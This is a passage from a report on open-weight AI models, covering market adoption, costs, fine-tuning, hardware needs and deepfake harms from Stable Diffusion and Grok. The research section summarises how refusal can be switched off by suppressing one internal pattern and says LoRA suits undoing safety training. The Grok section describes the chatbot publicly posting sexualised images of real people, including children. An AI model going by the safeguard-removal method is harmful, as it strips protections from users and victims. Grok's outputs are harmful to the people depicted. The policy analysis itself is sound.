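The same study measures market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. In early 2023 the index stood at 4,558, of which OpenAI's 65 per cent share contributed 65² = 4,225. By early 2026 OpenAI's share had fallen to 34 per cent and the index to 2,086. The market has become more competitive, but DeepSeek gained only 13 of the 31 percentage points OpenAI lost. The study had no sales records, so it estimated the shares from indirect data.

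### Adoption in 2026

The market changed quickly after the 2025 studies. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) analyses requests through the company's gateway, a service that connects applications to many models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* tracks requests through the same gateway into August. Nolan reports figures from Ramp, a company that tracks its business customers' spending.

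| Source | What it measures | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter, 2025 | 20% of tokens, under 5% of revenue |
| Demirer and colleagues | OpenRouter, 2025 | Under 30% of tokens |
| Vercel | Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | 36% of tokens, 8.6% of spending |
| Constellation Research | Vercel's gateway, 22 August 2026 | 62% of tokens |
| Nolan | Ramp's customers that buy AI, July 2026 | 6.1% pay for a platform offering open models |

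Open-weight models account for a large and growing share of use but a small share of spending. In July, Anthropic received 65 per cent of spending on Vercel's gateway for 30 per cent of the tokens. This is partly because customers use different models for different jobs. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers choose models close to the best available, while people who want translation or role-play often choose much weaker ones. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that even very large price differences do not shift all demand to open models.

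None of these figures represents the whole market, since developers who use a gateway can already switch models easily. They also capture little of Qwen's use. Vercel's open-weight figures for July count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. In the same month, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), but none of the five was a Qwen model. Qwen leads in downloads and modifications, and much of that use never passes through a marketplace.

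### The OECD's 2026 paper on economic benefits

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and asked the OECD for a paper on the economic case for openness. The resulting paper, *Benefits of AI openness*, covers code, data and computing resources as well as weights. It reports a link between open-source AI activity and economic growth in a sample of 33 countries. According to Digital Watch, the OECD measured this activity by contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

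This is weak evidence about open weights. A growing economy may employ more programmers, who contribute more code, and a company can build a product on Qwen without contributing anything to GitHub. The paper also says that open models, when released, perform about 90 per cent as well as closed ones. Nagle and Yue give the same figure, so the two estimates may not be independent.

The OECD left risks outside the paper's scope, so the paper can inform only the benefit half of the OECD's own test. G7 digital ministers cited it that May to support the view that open-weight models can raise national income. Their statement, which the G7 (2026) published as a non-binding reference, acknowledges that governments should consider misuse, security and accountability when they assess openness, but leaves these problems for future work.

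### What researchers can examine

Courts and authors want to know whether language models contain copies of copyrighted books. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* by giving each model a short passage from a book and calculating the probability that it would continue with the next 50 tokens exactly as printed. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so a model that gives each correct token a probability of 99 per cent will reproduce all 50 with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. Such a high figure is very unlikely unless the model has memorised the text.

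One study found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, each with a probability above 50 per cent. It also found that the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested. Both results matter in a copyright dispute because they show that memorisation varies by model and book.

With the weights, a researcher can calculate these probabilities directly. Most commercial APIs do not report them for text the user supplies. Using an API, a researcher could send the same passage thousands of times and count how often the model continues it exactly, but this is expensive, and the developer's filters might block the answers.

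Researchers can also change a model's internal workings to find out what they do. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the numbers inside 13 open-weight chat models, including several Qwen models, as they processed harmful and harmless requests. In each model, it found one pattern that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing the pattern made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The experiment explains why refusal training is so fragile, but it also gives anyone with the weights a way to disable refusal.

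Researchers cannot answer many questions about a model from its weights alone if the developer keeps the training data private. A model may have been trained on a book it cannot reproduce. Even when it can reproduce a book, researchers cannot tell from the weights whether the developer bought the book, copied it from a pirate site or collected quotations from many websites. Nor can they easily tell whether a model scored well on a benchmark because the questions were in its training data. AI Singapore has published part of the data it used to adapt Qwen, but that data does not show what was in the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba trained Qwen3. The problem is growing because developers of open-weight models are disclosing less about their training data, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

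### Sovereignty and dependence on China

Governments and companies also want models that no foreign supplier can switch off. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for about three weeks on national security grounds. After the model returned to Vercel's gateway on 1 July, total use soon recovered, but nine in ten of the teams that used it that month were new to it. Many earlier customers had evidently found alternatives, which they would not have needed to do if they had been running a downloaded model.

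Running a model offline also keeps sensitive records in-house, but this protects them only if the organisation can secure its own computers. The Decoder reports that more than a third of the large companies in an investor's survey preferred closed models, for reasons including data security and a shortage of skilled staff.

Critics reply that building on Qwen replaces a country's dependence on the United States with dependence on China. TNW reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's best models. A restriction could not disable the copies Singapore already has, but Singapore would receive no newer models, and an old model becomes less useful as others improve. Alibaba also gave technical support for the first Qwen version of SEA-LION, and downloaded weights do not replace that help. A company in the United States also faces the risk that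 its own government might ban Chinese models.

Singapore has already replaced one foreign base model with another and could do so again, but the replacement would probably be weaker. By Hugging Face's count, Chinese developers released the most capable open model in almost every month of 2026. Open weights give a government time to find an alternative, which reduces its dependence on foreign developers but does not end it.

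### Which gains need downloadable weights

Most customers who benefit from low prices rent an open-weight model from a host instead of downloading it. Some could get similar savings from a cheap closed model. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs about a sixth of the average price on Vercel's gateway, although DeepSeek's cheapest model costs only a sixteenth. Open weights let hosts compete with each other, but a developer could create some of that competition by licensing a closed model to several cloud companies.

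Similarly, customisation does not always require open weights. Harvey built its product by customising closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before it turned to Kimi K3. API access is enough for a company that wants a model to write in its house style or follow its procedures, but a team needs open weights to merge models, as AI Singapore did, or to publish the result for others to improve.

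A developer could give approved outside researchers an API that reports the model's probabilities and internal values. This would make the memorisation study possible without a public release. But the developer would choose the researchers and could end their access, which is awkward when the research is meant to hold that developer to account. An independent body could manage access instead.

Offline use and protection against being cut off do require a copy of the weights. A private contract, as in the hospital example, would work for large institutions with lawyers and a budget, but would do little for a small company or a student. Much of the case for public release depends on benefits to people whom no developer would think of offering a contract.

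### Why Alibaba releases some models and keeps others

Developers that publish weights lose sales because other companies can host the model and keep the revenue. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that developers must expect longer-term returns. The estimate assumes that companies choose openness because they expect it to be profitable.

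Alibaba's long-term return could come from its cloud business. A developer who learns to work with Qwen may later rent Alibaba's computers to run it, and TNW reports that the company promotes its models through its cloud in Southeast Asia and Africa. Alibaba also benefits from outsiders' improvements, because it can study popular derivatives that it didn't pay to develop.

Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max, which it released in 2025 and sells through its cloud. This is probably because customers will pay most for the best model, and Alibaba can charge more for it if no other company can host it. The smaller open models still attract developers who may later become customers.

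Alibaba now also wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models. It can add this condition to the licences of future releases, but it has published many existing Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which grants rights that Alibaba cannot revoke.

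## DeepSeek-R1: how falling computing costs widen access

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, then the best-known closed reasoning model, at a small fraction of the price. Training, running and adapting a model are separate expenses that fall at different rates, and each keeps out different people. Many commentators overlooked these differences when they took R1's low price as proof that advanced AI had become cheap.

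### What DeepSeek spent and charged

DeepSeek made R1 by giving further training to V3, a language model it had released a month earlier. Its technical report on V3 counts 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

In a later paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. Adding this to the V3 figure gives a total of about $5.9 million, which covers only the final training runs. DeepSeek states that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments. That figure also leaves out salaries and uses a rental price in place of the cost of owning the chips. The total is roughly what another company would pay to repeat the final runs if it already knew how, and a company without that knowledge would pay much more.

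Users noticed the price of running R1. DeepSeek's API charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, and the gap for input tokens was similar. A 10,000-token answer therefore cost about 2 cents with R1 and about 60 cents with o1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group's work on the subject, likewise puts R1's cost at about a thirtieth of o1's. Part of the gap was probably OpenAI's profit margin, since few companies then sold reasoning models.

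Sellers barely changed the listed prices of existing models in the eight weeks after R1's release, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). Customers got cheaper AI by switching to new models. At the end of January, OpenAI released o3-mini for $1.10 per million input tokens, less than a tenth of o1's price. At its highest setting, o3-mini scored 77 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75 per cent for o1, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI may have set o3-mini's price before it saw R1.

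### Chip prices

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more computing performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 66 per cent. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

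These figures use purchase prices and the manufacturers' peak speeds, so they do not reflect the higher rental prices that customers faced in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rental price of Nvidia's H100 rose by 40 per cent. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that providers had sold out of chips for short-term rental.

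Rental prices rose most steeply for the newest chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts their median price at $2.12 an hour in October 2024 and $5.45 in November 2026. The price of chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and older chips became cheaper. Some of the increase for the newest chips may come from a change in which chips providers list, because Sarı takes the median of whatever is on offer each month. Memory has also become more expensive. Epoch AI reports that demand from AI companies raised memory prices for phones and games consoles in 2025, and SemiAnalysis describes a further spike in 2026.

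A task can still become cheaper when hardware becomes more expensive. If the price of renting a chip rises by 40 per cent, but a new model does the same task with a third of the computation, the task costs about 47 per cent of what it did before (1.4 ÷ 3).

### Training efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the computation required falls by a factor of two to six each year. For example, Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. Five months later, DeepSeek released V3, which took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or about an eleventh as much, and scored higher on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. But one pair of models cannot establish a yearly rate, and Meta may not have been trying to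 save computation.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites figures from 3 to 60 times a year. Differences in scale may explain some of the disagreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a published estimate of a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, about 2.7-fold a year, with its own experiments on small models. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, it finds that the improvement could be as little as 20-fold over the decade, or 35 per cent a year, which is slower than hardware improved. Much of the progress came from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation.

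Better training methods have therefore helped large companies much more than hobbyists who train small models from scratch. These companies have spent the savings on bigger models. Training compute for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Cheaper training might add a few more developers like DeepSeek, but most people get access to advanced AI because somebody else has paid to train it.

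### The price of a fixed level of ability

For users, the important figure is the price of getting a model to do a given task. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the gains from more efficient models and software, the study looked only at open-weight models, whose hosts face too much competition to charge much above cost, and then removed the effect of better hardware. The remaining improvement was threefold each year.

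Zhang and colleagues use more recent data from the OpenRouter marketplace, up to October 2026. After adjusting for ability, speed and other features, they find that the price of AI fell by 71 per cent a year. This is slower than the estimate in *The Price of Progress*, probably in part because that study follows the cheapest models at each level, while Zhang and colleagues give more weight to the models that customers use most. They also find that the price of a particular model rarely falls after its launch. DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August 2026.

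Falling prices have given people with small budgets access to what was recently the best AI, but the current best model has become more expensive to use. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the leading model on its benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models are larger and write out much longer reasoning. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a model uses a hundred times as many, its answer costs ten times as much. In November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value on GPQA-Diamond at low and mid-range prices, but closed models had most of the highest scores.

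### Fine-tuning and distillation

There is no comparable price index for adapting a model, because the cost depends on the task and the model. Two techniques can make that cost very low.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of weights that fine-tuning has to adjust. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids. In a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust all one million weights. LoRA instead trains one column of 1,000 numbers and one row of 1,000 numbers. Multiplying each number in the column by each number in the row gives a full grid of changes, which the program adds to the original weights. Training 2,000 numbers therefore produces a million changes, but in a simple pattern where every row is a multiple of the same row. Adding more pairs of columns and rows allows more complicated patterns. The number of pairs is called the "rank".

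With a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the saving is:

- all weights: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- LoRA: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many

Adjusting fewer numbers helps mainly by saving memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for every weight it adjusts, to hold the weight, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. Fine-tuning all of a model with 27 billion weights would take 432 gigabytes (GB), which requires a server. If LoRA adjusts 1/256 as many numbers, the adjusted numbers take only 1.7 GB, and the original weights can stay compressed in 13.5 GB. The total of about 15 GB, plus some working space, fits on one gaming graphics card.

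LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning, is better suited to changing how a model behaves than to teaching it a large body of new facts. Removing refusals is a change in behaviour, and Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single pattern in each model they studied. LoRA is therefore well suited to undoing a model's safety training.

Distillation saves on training data and experiments, because an existing model supplies the answers. AI Singapore trained its model to match another model's probabilities, but DeepSeek used a simpler method. It fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the text of about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5 32B scores 47 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch AI's data, and the version DeepSeek distilled from R1 scores 62 per cent. Four months later, DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into a model with only 8 billion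 weights, which scores 61 per cent.

Researchers at Stanford University and other institutions fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on only 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model and called the result s1. They report that the training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, which would cost around $16 at the March 2026 rental price. The model scores about 60 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, and a second version, trained on R1's solutions, scores 64 per cent. Like DeepSeek's figure, the $16 excludes the cost of earlier research, including choosing the 1,000 questions. Qwen must already have had most of the necessary knowledge.

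Developers can also distil closed models in this way, and American companies have accused Chinese rivals of doing so without permission.

### Who can run which model

A computer needs enough fast memory to hold a model's weights, and the calculation is simple:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights with 16 bits each. Users can round them to 4 bits, which usually makes the model slightly less accurate but cuts the memory it needs to a quarter. A model with 27 billion weights needs 54 GB at 16 bits, but 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits in the 32 GB of memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500 in August 2025 according to Epoch AI, while the 16-bit version does not.

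Shen (2026) reports in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight, the model needs 1,400 GB, which would fill the memory of 44 gaming cards.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated R1 distilled into Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 4.1 GB | A good laptop |
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5 | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One gaming card |
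| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 117.5 GB | Two H100 chips |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 335.5 GB | One server with eight H100s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three servers with eight H100s each |

The model also needs some memory for the text it is working on, so these are minimum figures. Many large models have a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the weights to produce each token. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. This makes the model faster and cheaper to run, but the computer still has to store all the weights because the next token may need different ones. A user can keep some of them in slower memory or on a disk, but answers then take much longer.

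### Whether size keeps individuals out

Some people argue that the largest open-weight models add little risk from individuals, because a fraudster or stalker can't run Kimi K3 on a home computer and an organisation that owns three AI servers probably has other ways to do harm. The argument holds for private hardware, since 24 H100 chips would cost over $600,000 at the 2025 price of $26,000 each that Epoch AI uses, not counting the rest of the servers.

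Users can rent the servers instead of buying them. At the one-year contract price of $2.35 per chip per hour, 24 H100s cost about $56 an hour, or $450 for an eight-hour day. A short rental may cost more, and in a shortage a small customer may not find 24 chips at all. Still, a determined individual could manage this, and a criminal group could do so easily. The cloud company knows who is paying but does not usually read the output of a customer's model.

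Using a host's API is cheaper still. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Moonshot's prices for K3's successor as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so writing a 500-token email costs half a cent. A customer banned by one host can try another, so the protection that monitoring provides depends on the least careful company offering the model.

The size of the largest models also protects against misuse by individuals only until someone makes a smaller model with the same ability. A single team can rent servers for a few days, have the large model write training examples, and use them to train a model that fits on a gaming graphics card. Everyone else can then download the smaller model. Size makes misuse by individuals less likely in the months after a release, but a risk assessment should not treat it as a lasting safeguard.

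### From closed model to home computer

A level of performance on GPQA-Diamond that only OpenAI could supply in December 2024 reached gaming computers about seven months later. OpenAI's o1, available only as a service, scored 75 per cent that December. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported 71.5 per cent for R1, which anyone with a suitable server could run. In July, the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights and scores 74 per cent in Epoch AI's data. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, it needs 16 GB of memory, although compression may lower its score a little.

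Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a model running on the best gaming graphics card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier on four measures of ability. It warns that the lag may be longer in everyday use, because developers are more likely to tune small models than larger ones to particular benchmarks. Higher memory prices could slow the spread of capable models to home computers but would not reverse it, since people can run newer models on cards they already own.

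The gap between closed models and open models of any size is shorter. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by three months on average. In May 2026, it published an analysis that found an average lag of four months for the period from January 2026. The gap in capability between the best closed and open models in that analysis was similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

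*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest figures for the lag between open-weight and closed models. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

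This kind of lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the best existing model is probably longer. The lag also varies by subject, and Epoch AI puts it at about seven months for interpreting photos of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cybersecurity.

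For a developer applying the marginal test, the lag limits how long a closed model's safeguards can contain the risk from its abilities. If open-weight models catch up in four months, defenders have about four months to prepare for people who can use the same abilities without supervision, and longer to prepare for people who can do so at home.

### Whether cheaper computing shifts the balance

*AI Openness* warns that falling computing costs make both beneficial and harmful uses easier. This is true, but the balance between them could still get better or worse. Suppose a model does 100 units of good and 20 units of harm in a year, and computing then becomes much cheaper.

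| What happens | Benefit | Harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in cost | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Both triple | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Benefit triples, harm grows tenfold | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Benefit triples, harm grows twentyfold | 300 | 400 | −100 |

If benefit and harm both triple, the net benefit also triples. But three times as many people may be harmed, so a government that has set a limit on total harm might still have to act. The balance becomes less favourable only if harm grows faster than benefit. That could happen if cost had been holding back malicious users more than legitimate ones, or if defences adapt too slowly to contain the extra misuse.

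Cost was never much of an obstacle to some kinds of misuse. A fraudster who hopes to steal hundreds of dollars will readily pay half a cent for an email, so a drop to a twentieth of a cent would make little difference. Finding victims and moving the stolen money are bigger obstacles. Price matters more for tasks that take a model many hours, such as turning a published security fix into a working attack, which cost Epoch AI about $1,000 per attack with an open-weight model. But defenders pay the same prices, and a software company can usually afford more computing than a lone attacker.

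Cost probably restrains malicious users more than legitimate ones. Most legitimate customers are content to use a monitored service, so they can share expensive hardware with thousands of others and pay only for the tokens they use. Someone who needs to avoid monitoring has to rent or buy enough hardware for a private copy. Smaller and more efficient models remove this extra expense, which mainly helps people who want privacy. Some of these users, such as hospitals with confidential records, have good reasons for wanting it, so the change is not purely harmful. But it means the falling cost of running a capable model at home deserves more attention than the fall in API prices.

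The claim that malicious users gain more from cheap computing is plausible for private copies, but it has not been measured and there is little direct evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues report that weekly use of OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, but these figures exclude private copies and do not show how much of the growth came from lower prices or how much of the use was malicious.

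One defence is to regulate the computing power used for training, since large clusters of chips are expensive and hard to hide. *The Closing Window* points out that governments must keep lowering any compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, and that the approach would probably fail altogether if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. That is a long way off, because leading developers now use more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The more immediate problem is that a training threshold does not restrict people who download and adapt a finished model.

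Another defence, people's ability to recognise AI-generated content, has weakened. In a study by Epoch AI, American adults correctly identified about 71 per cent of images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but only 54 per cent of images from models released since 2025, when guessing would give about 50. The study tested unaided eyesight, and detection software or social media rules may do better. However, better detection only partly helps people whose faces appear in fake sexual images, because these images can cause harm even when everyone knows they are fake.

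## Stable Diffusion: deepfakes from image models that anyone can run

Stability AI published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Like OpenAI's earlier closed model DALL-E 2, it turns a written description into a picture, but it lacked DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures and highly offensive content, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). It ran on an ordinary gaming computer. People soon used it to make deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, videos or recordings of identifiable people. Many of these were non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and some users made child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

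Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes precautions against misuse, including a licence that makes users responsible for ethical and legal use and a classifier that removed unwanted images by default. But users could switch the classifier off, according to ActuIA, and the misuse began before the official release. The company had first given the model to just over a thousand researchers, but a copy leaked, and users of the forum 4chan made nude images with it.

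### Child abuse images and the training data

In June 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, published an early study of the problem, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023). The study warned that images indistinguishable from photographs would soon be common. Thorn had sampled online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse and found that photorealistic AI images made up less than 1 per cent of the abuse files shared there. Many of the AI images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway released in October 2022.

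A year later the share was still about 1 per cent, according to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), but the proportion of AI images that looked photorealistic had risen from 66 to 82.8 per cent. This makes it harder for investigators to tell which images show a real child in danger. Offenders also make new images of past victims. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to examine such material, describes a woman in her twenties whose abuse ended when she was eight, but whose likeness offenders still use.

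*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the internet. Stable Diffusion's developers had drawn their training data from this list. The researchers did not view the abuse images, relying mainly on software that compares a short fingerprint of each picture, called a hash, with the hashes of known abuse images. They found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

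It is unclear how much these images affected the model. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but pointed out that a model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity. According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), Stability AI replied that it had filtered the LAION data before training. Some of the 1,008 images may therefore never have reached the model.

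LAION, the non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version eight months later. LAION checked the list against about 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links. LAION (2024) calls this number a strict upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound covers only images the organisations had already catalogued, and the kind of hash LAION used does not match cropped or resized copies. LAION had also filtered the original list, and concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough.

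The cleaned list can help developers of later models, but it doesn't change the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that people already have. Thorn also doubts that clean data would have prevented much of the abuse. Offenders mostly used versions of the model that hobbyists had trained further on adult sexual content. Thorn still recommends cleaning, partly because training on a victim's images exploits that victim again. It also advises developers not to train one model on both adult sexual content and pictures of children.

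### Shared models of real people

A deepfake model variant is a copy of an image model, or a small file that modifies one, fine-tuned to depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

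The researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, also hand-labelled 15,349 of the more widely used variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. Flux is an open-weight model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. About 2,080 of the labelled variants were for deepfakes, and 96 per cent of those depicted women.

| Base model | Variants examined | Made for deepfakes | Openly made for sexual content |
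|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 29% | 4.8% |

Most variants therefore had other purposes. This partly supports Stability AI's (2023) argument to the US Congress that open release lets developers adapt a model and build new applications with it. The argument is weaker for Flux, where more than a quarter of the variants were for making deepfakes.

The figures do not measure how many abusive images people made, since one download might lead to thousands of images or to none. Hawkins and colleagues chose not to run the variants, for ethical reasons, so they inferred each one's purpose from its name, tags and description. Only 14.5 per cent of the celebrity variants were tagged "sexy", and very few had a more explicit tag. But Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a variant was for. The researchers also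 could not count variants that people share privately.

Uploads of celebrity variants jumped in August 2024, the month Flux appeared. If Flux caused the jump, a better model can add considerably to the harm even when people already have a worse one. This matters for the marginal test because Stable Diffusion had been freely available for two years, and a reviewer might have expected another image model to add little risk. The timing suggests a link, but uploads were already growing before Flux, so it does not prove that Flux caused the jump.

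### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

Internet Watch Foundation analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to the foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. Analysts put 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos.

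*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images where analysts recorded age and sex.

The trend is less smooth than it appears from these numbers. The 2025 total of images and videos was 14 per cent higher than the 2024 total, which must have been about 7,040. Nearly all of those were still images, so the number of stills fell by about a third in 2025 before it rose again. The count depends partly on where analysts look and what offenders post there. It omits material on private devices and in encrypted chats, so it is a minimum and an unreliable measure of the exact growth rate.

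AI-generated material is still a small part of the CSAM problem. The IWF received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated examples in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). It confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds that year, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so about one report in 640 involved AI.

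Children are also reporting more fakes of themselves. A British service that helps under-18s remove sexual images received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some may have been made with ordinary editing software.

None of these counts separates open-weight models from closed ones. Offenders can remove the data that would identify the software. The IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for making AI-generated CSAM, but it bases this on what its analysts have observed of offenders, not on tracing each image.

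### Grok and the marginal risk of open weights

Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, is a closed service, and its safeguards failed badly for about two weeks. From late December 2025, users asked it to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

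The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that 23,000 of these showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The estimate for children corresponds to only about 100 pictures in the sample, so it could easily be wrong by a fifth in either direction. The sexualised images included people in swimwear or underwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, so the 3 million are not comparable with the IWF's counts of criminal images.

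Governments could act against Grok because one company controlled it. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X restricted the feature on 14 January, although the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images. Some countries lifted their bans after further safety measures, according to *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor. The legal process has been much slower than the technical fix, and Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation in October.

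Nobody could have ordered a similar change to every copy of Stable Diffusion. But being able to correct a service helps less if the service has already done enormous damage. Grok made about 270,000 sexualised images a day over 11 days. Nobody knows the real figure for an open-weight model, but if its users made 2,000 a day between them, a number chosen only for illustration, they would need about four years to match Grok's total. A closed model that is free, easy to use and connected to a social network can do more harm in a fortnight than an open one does in years.

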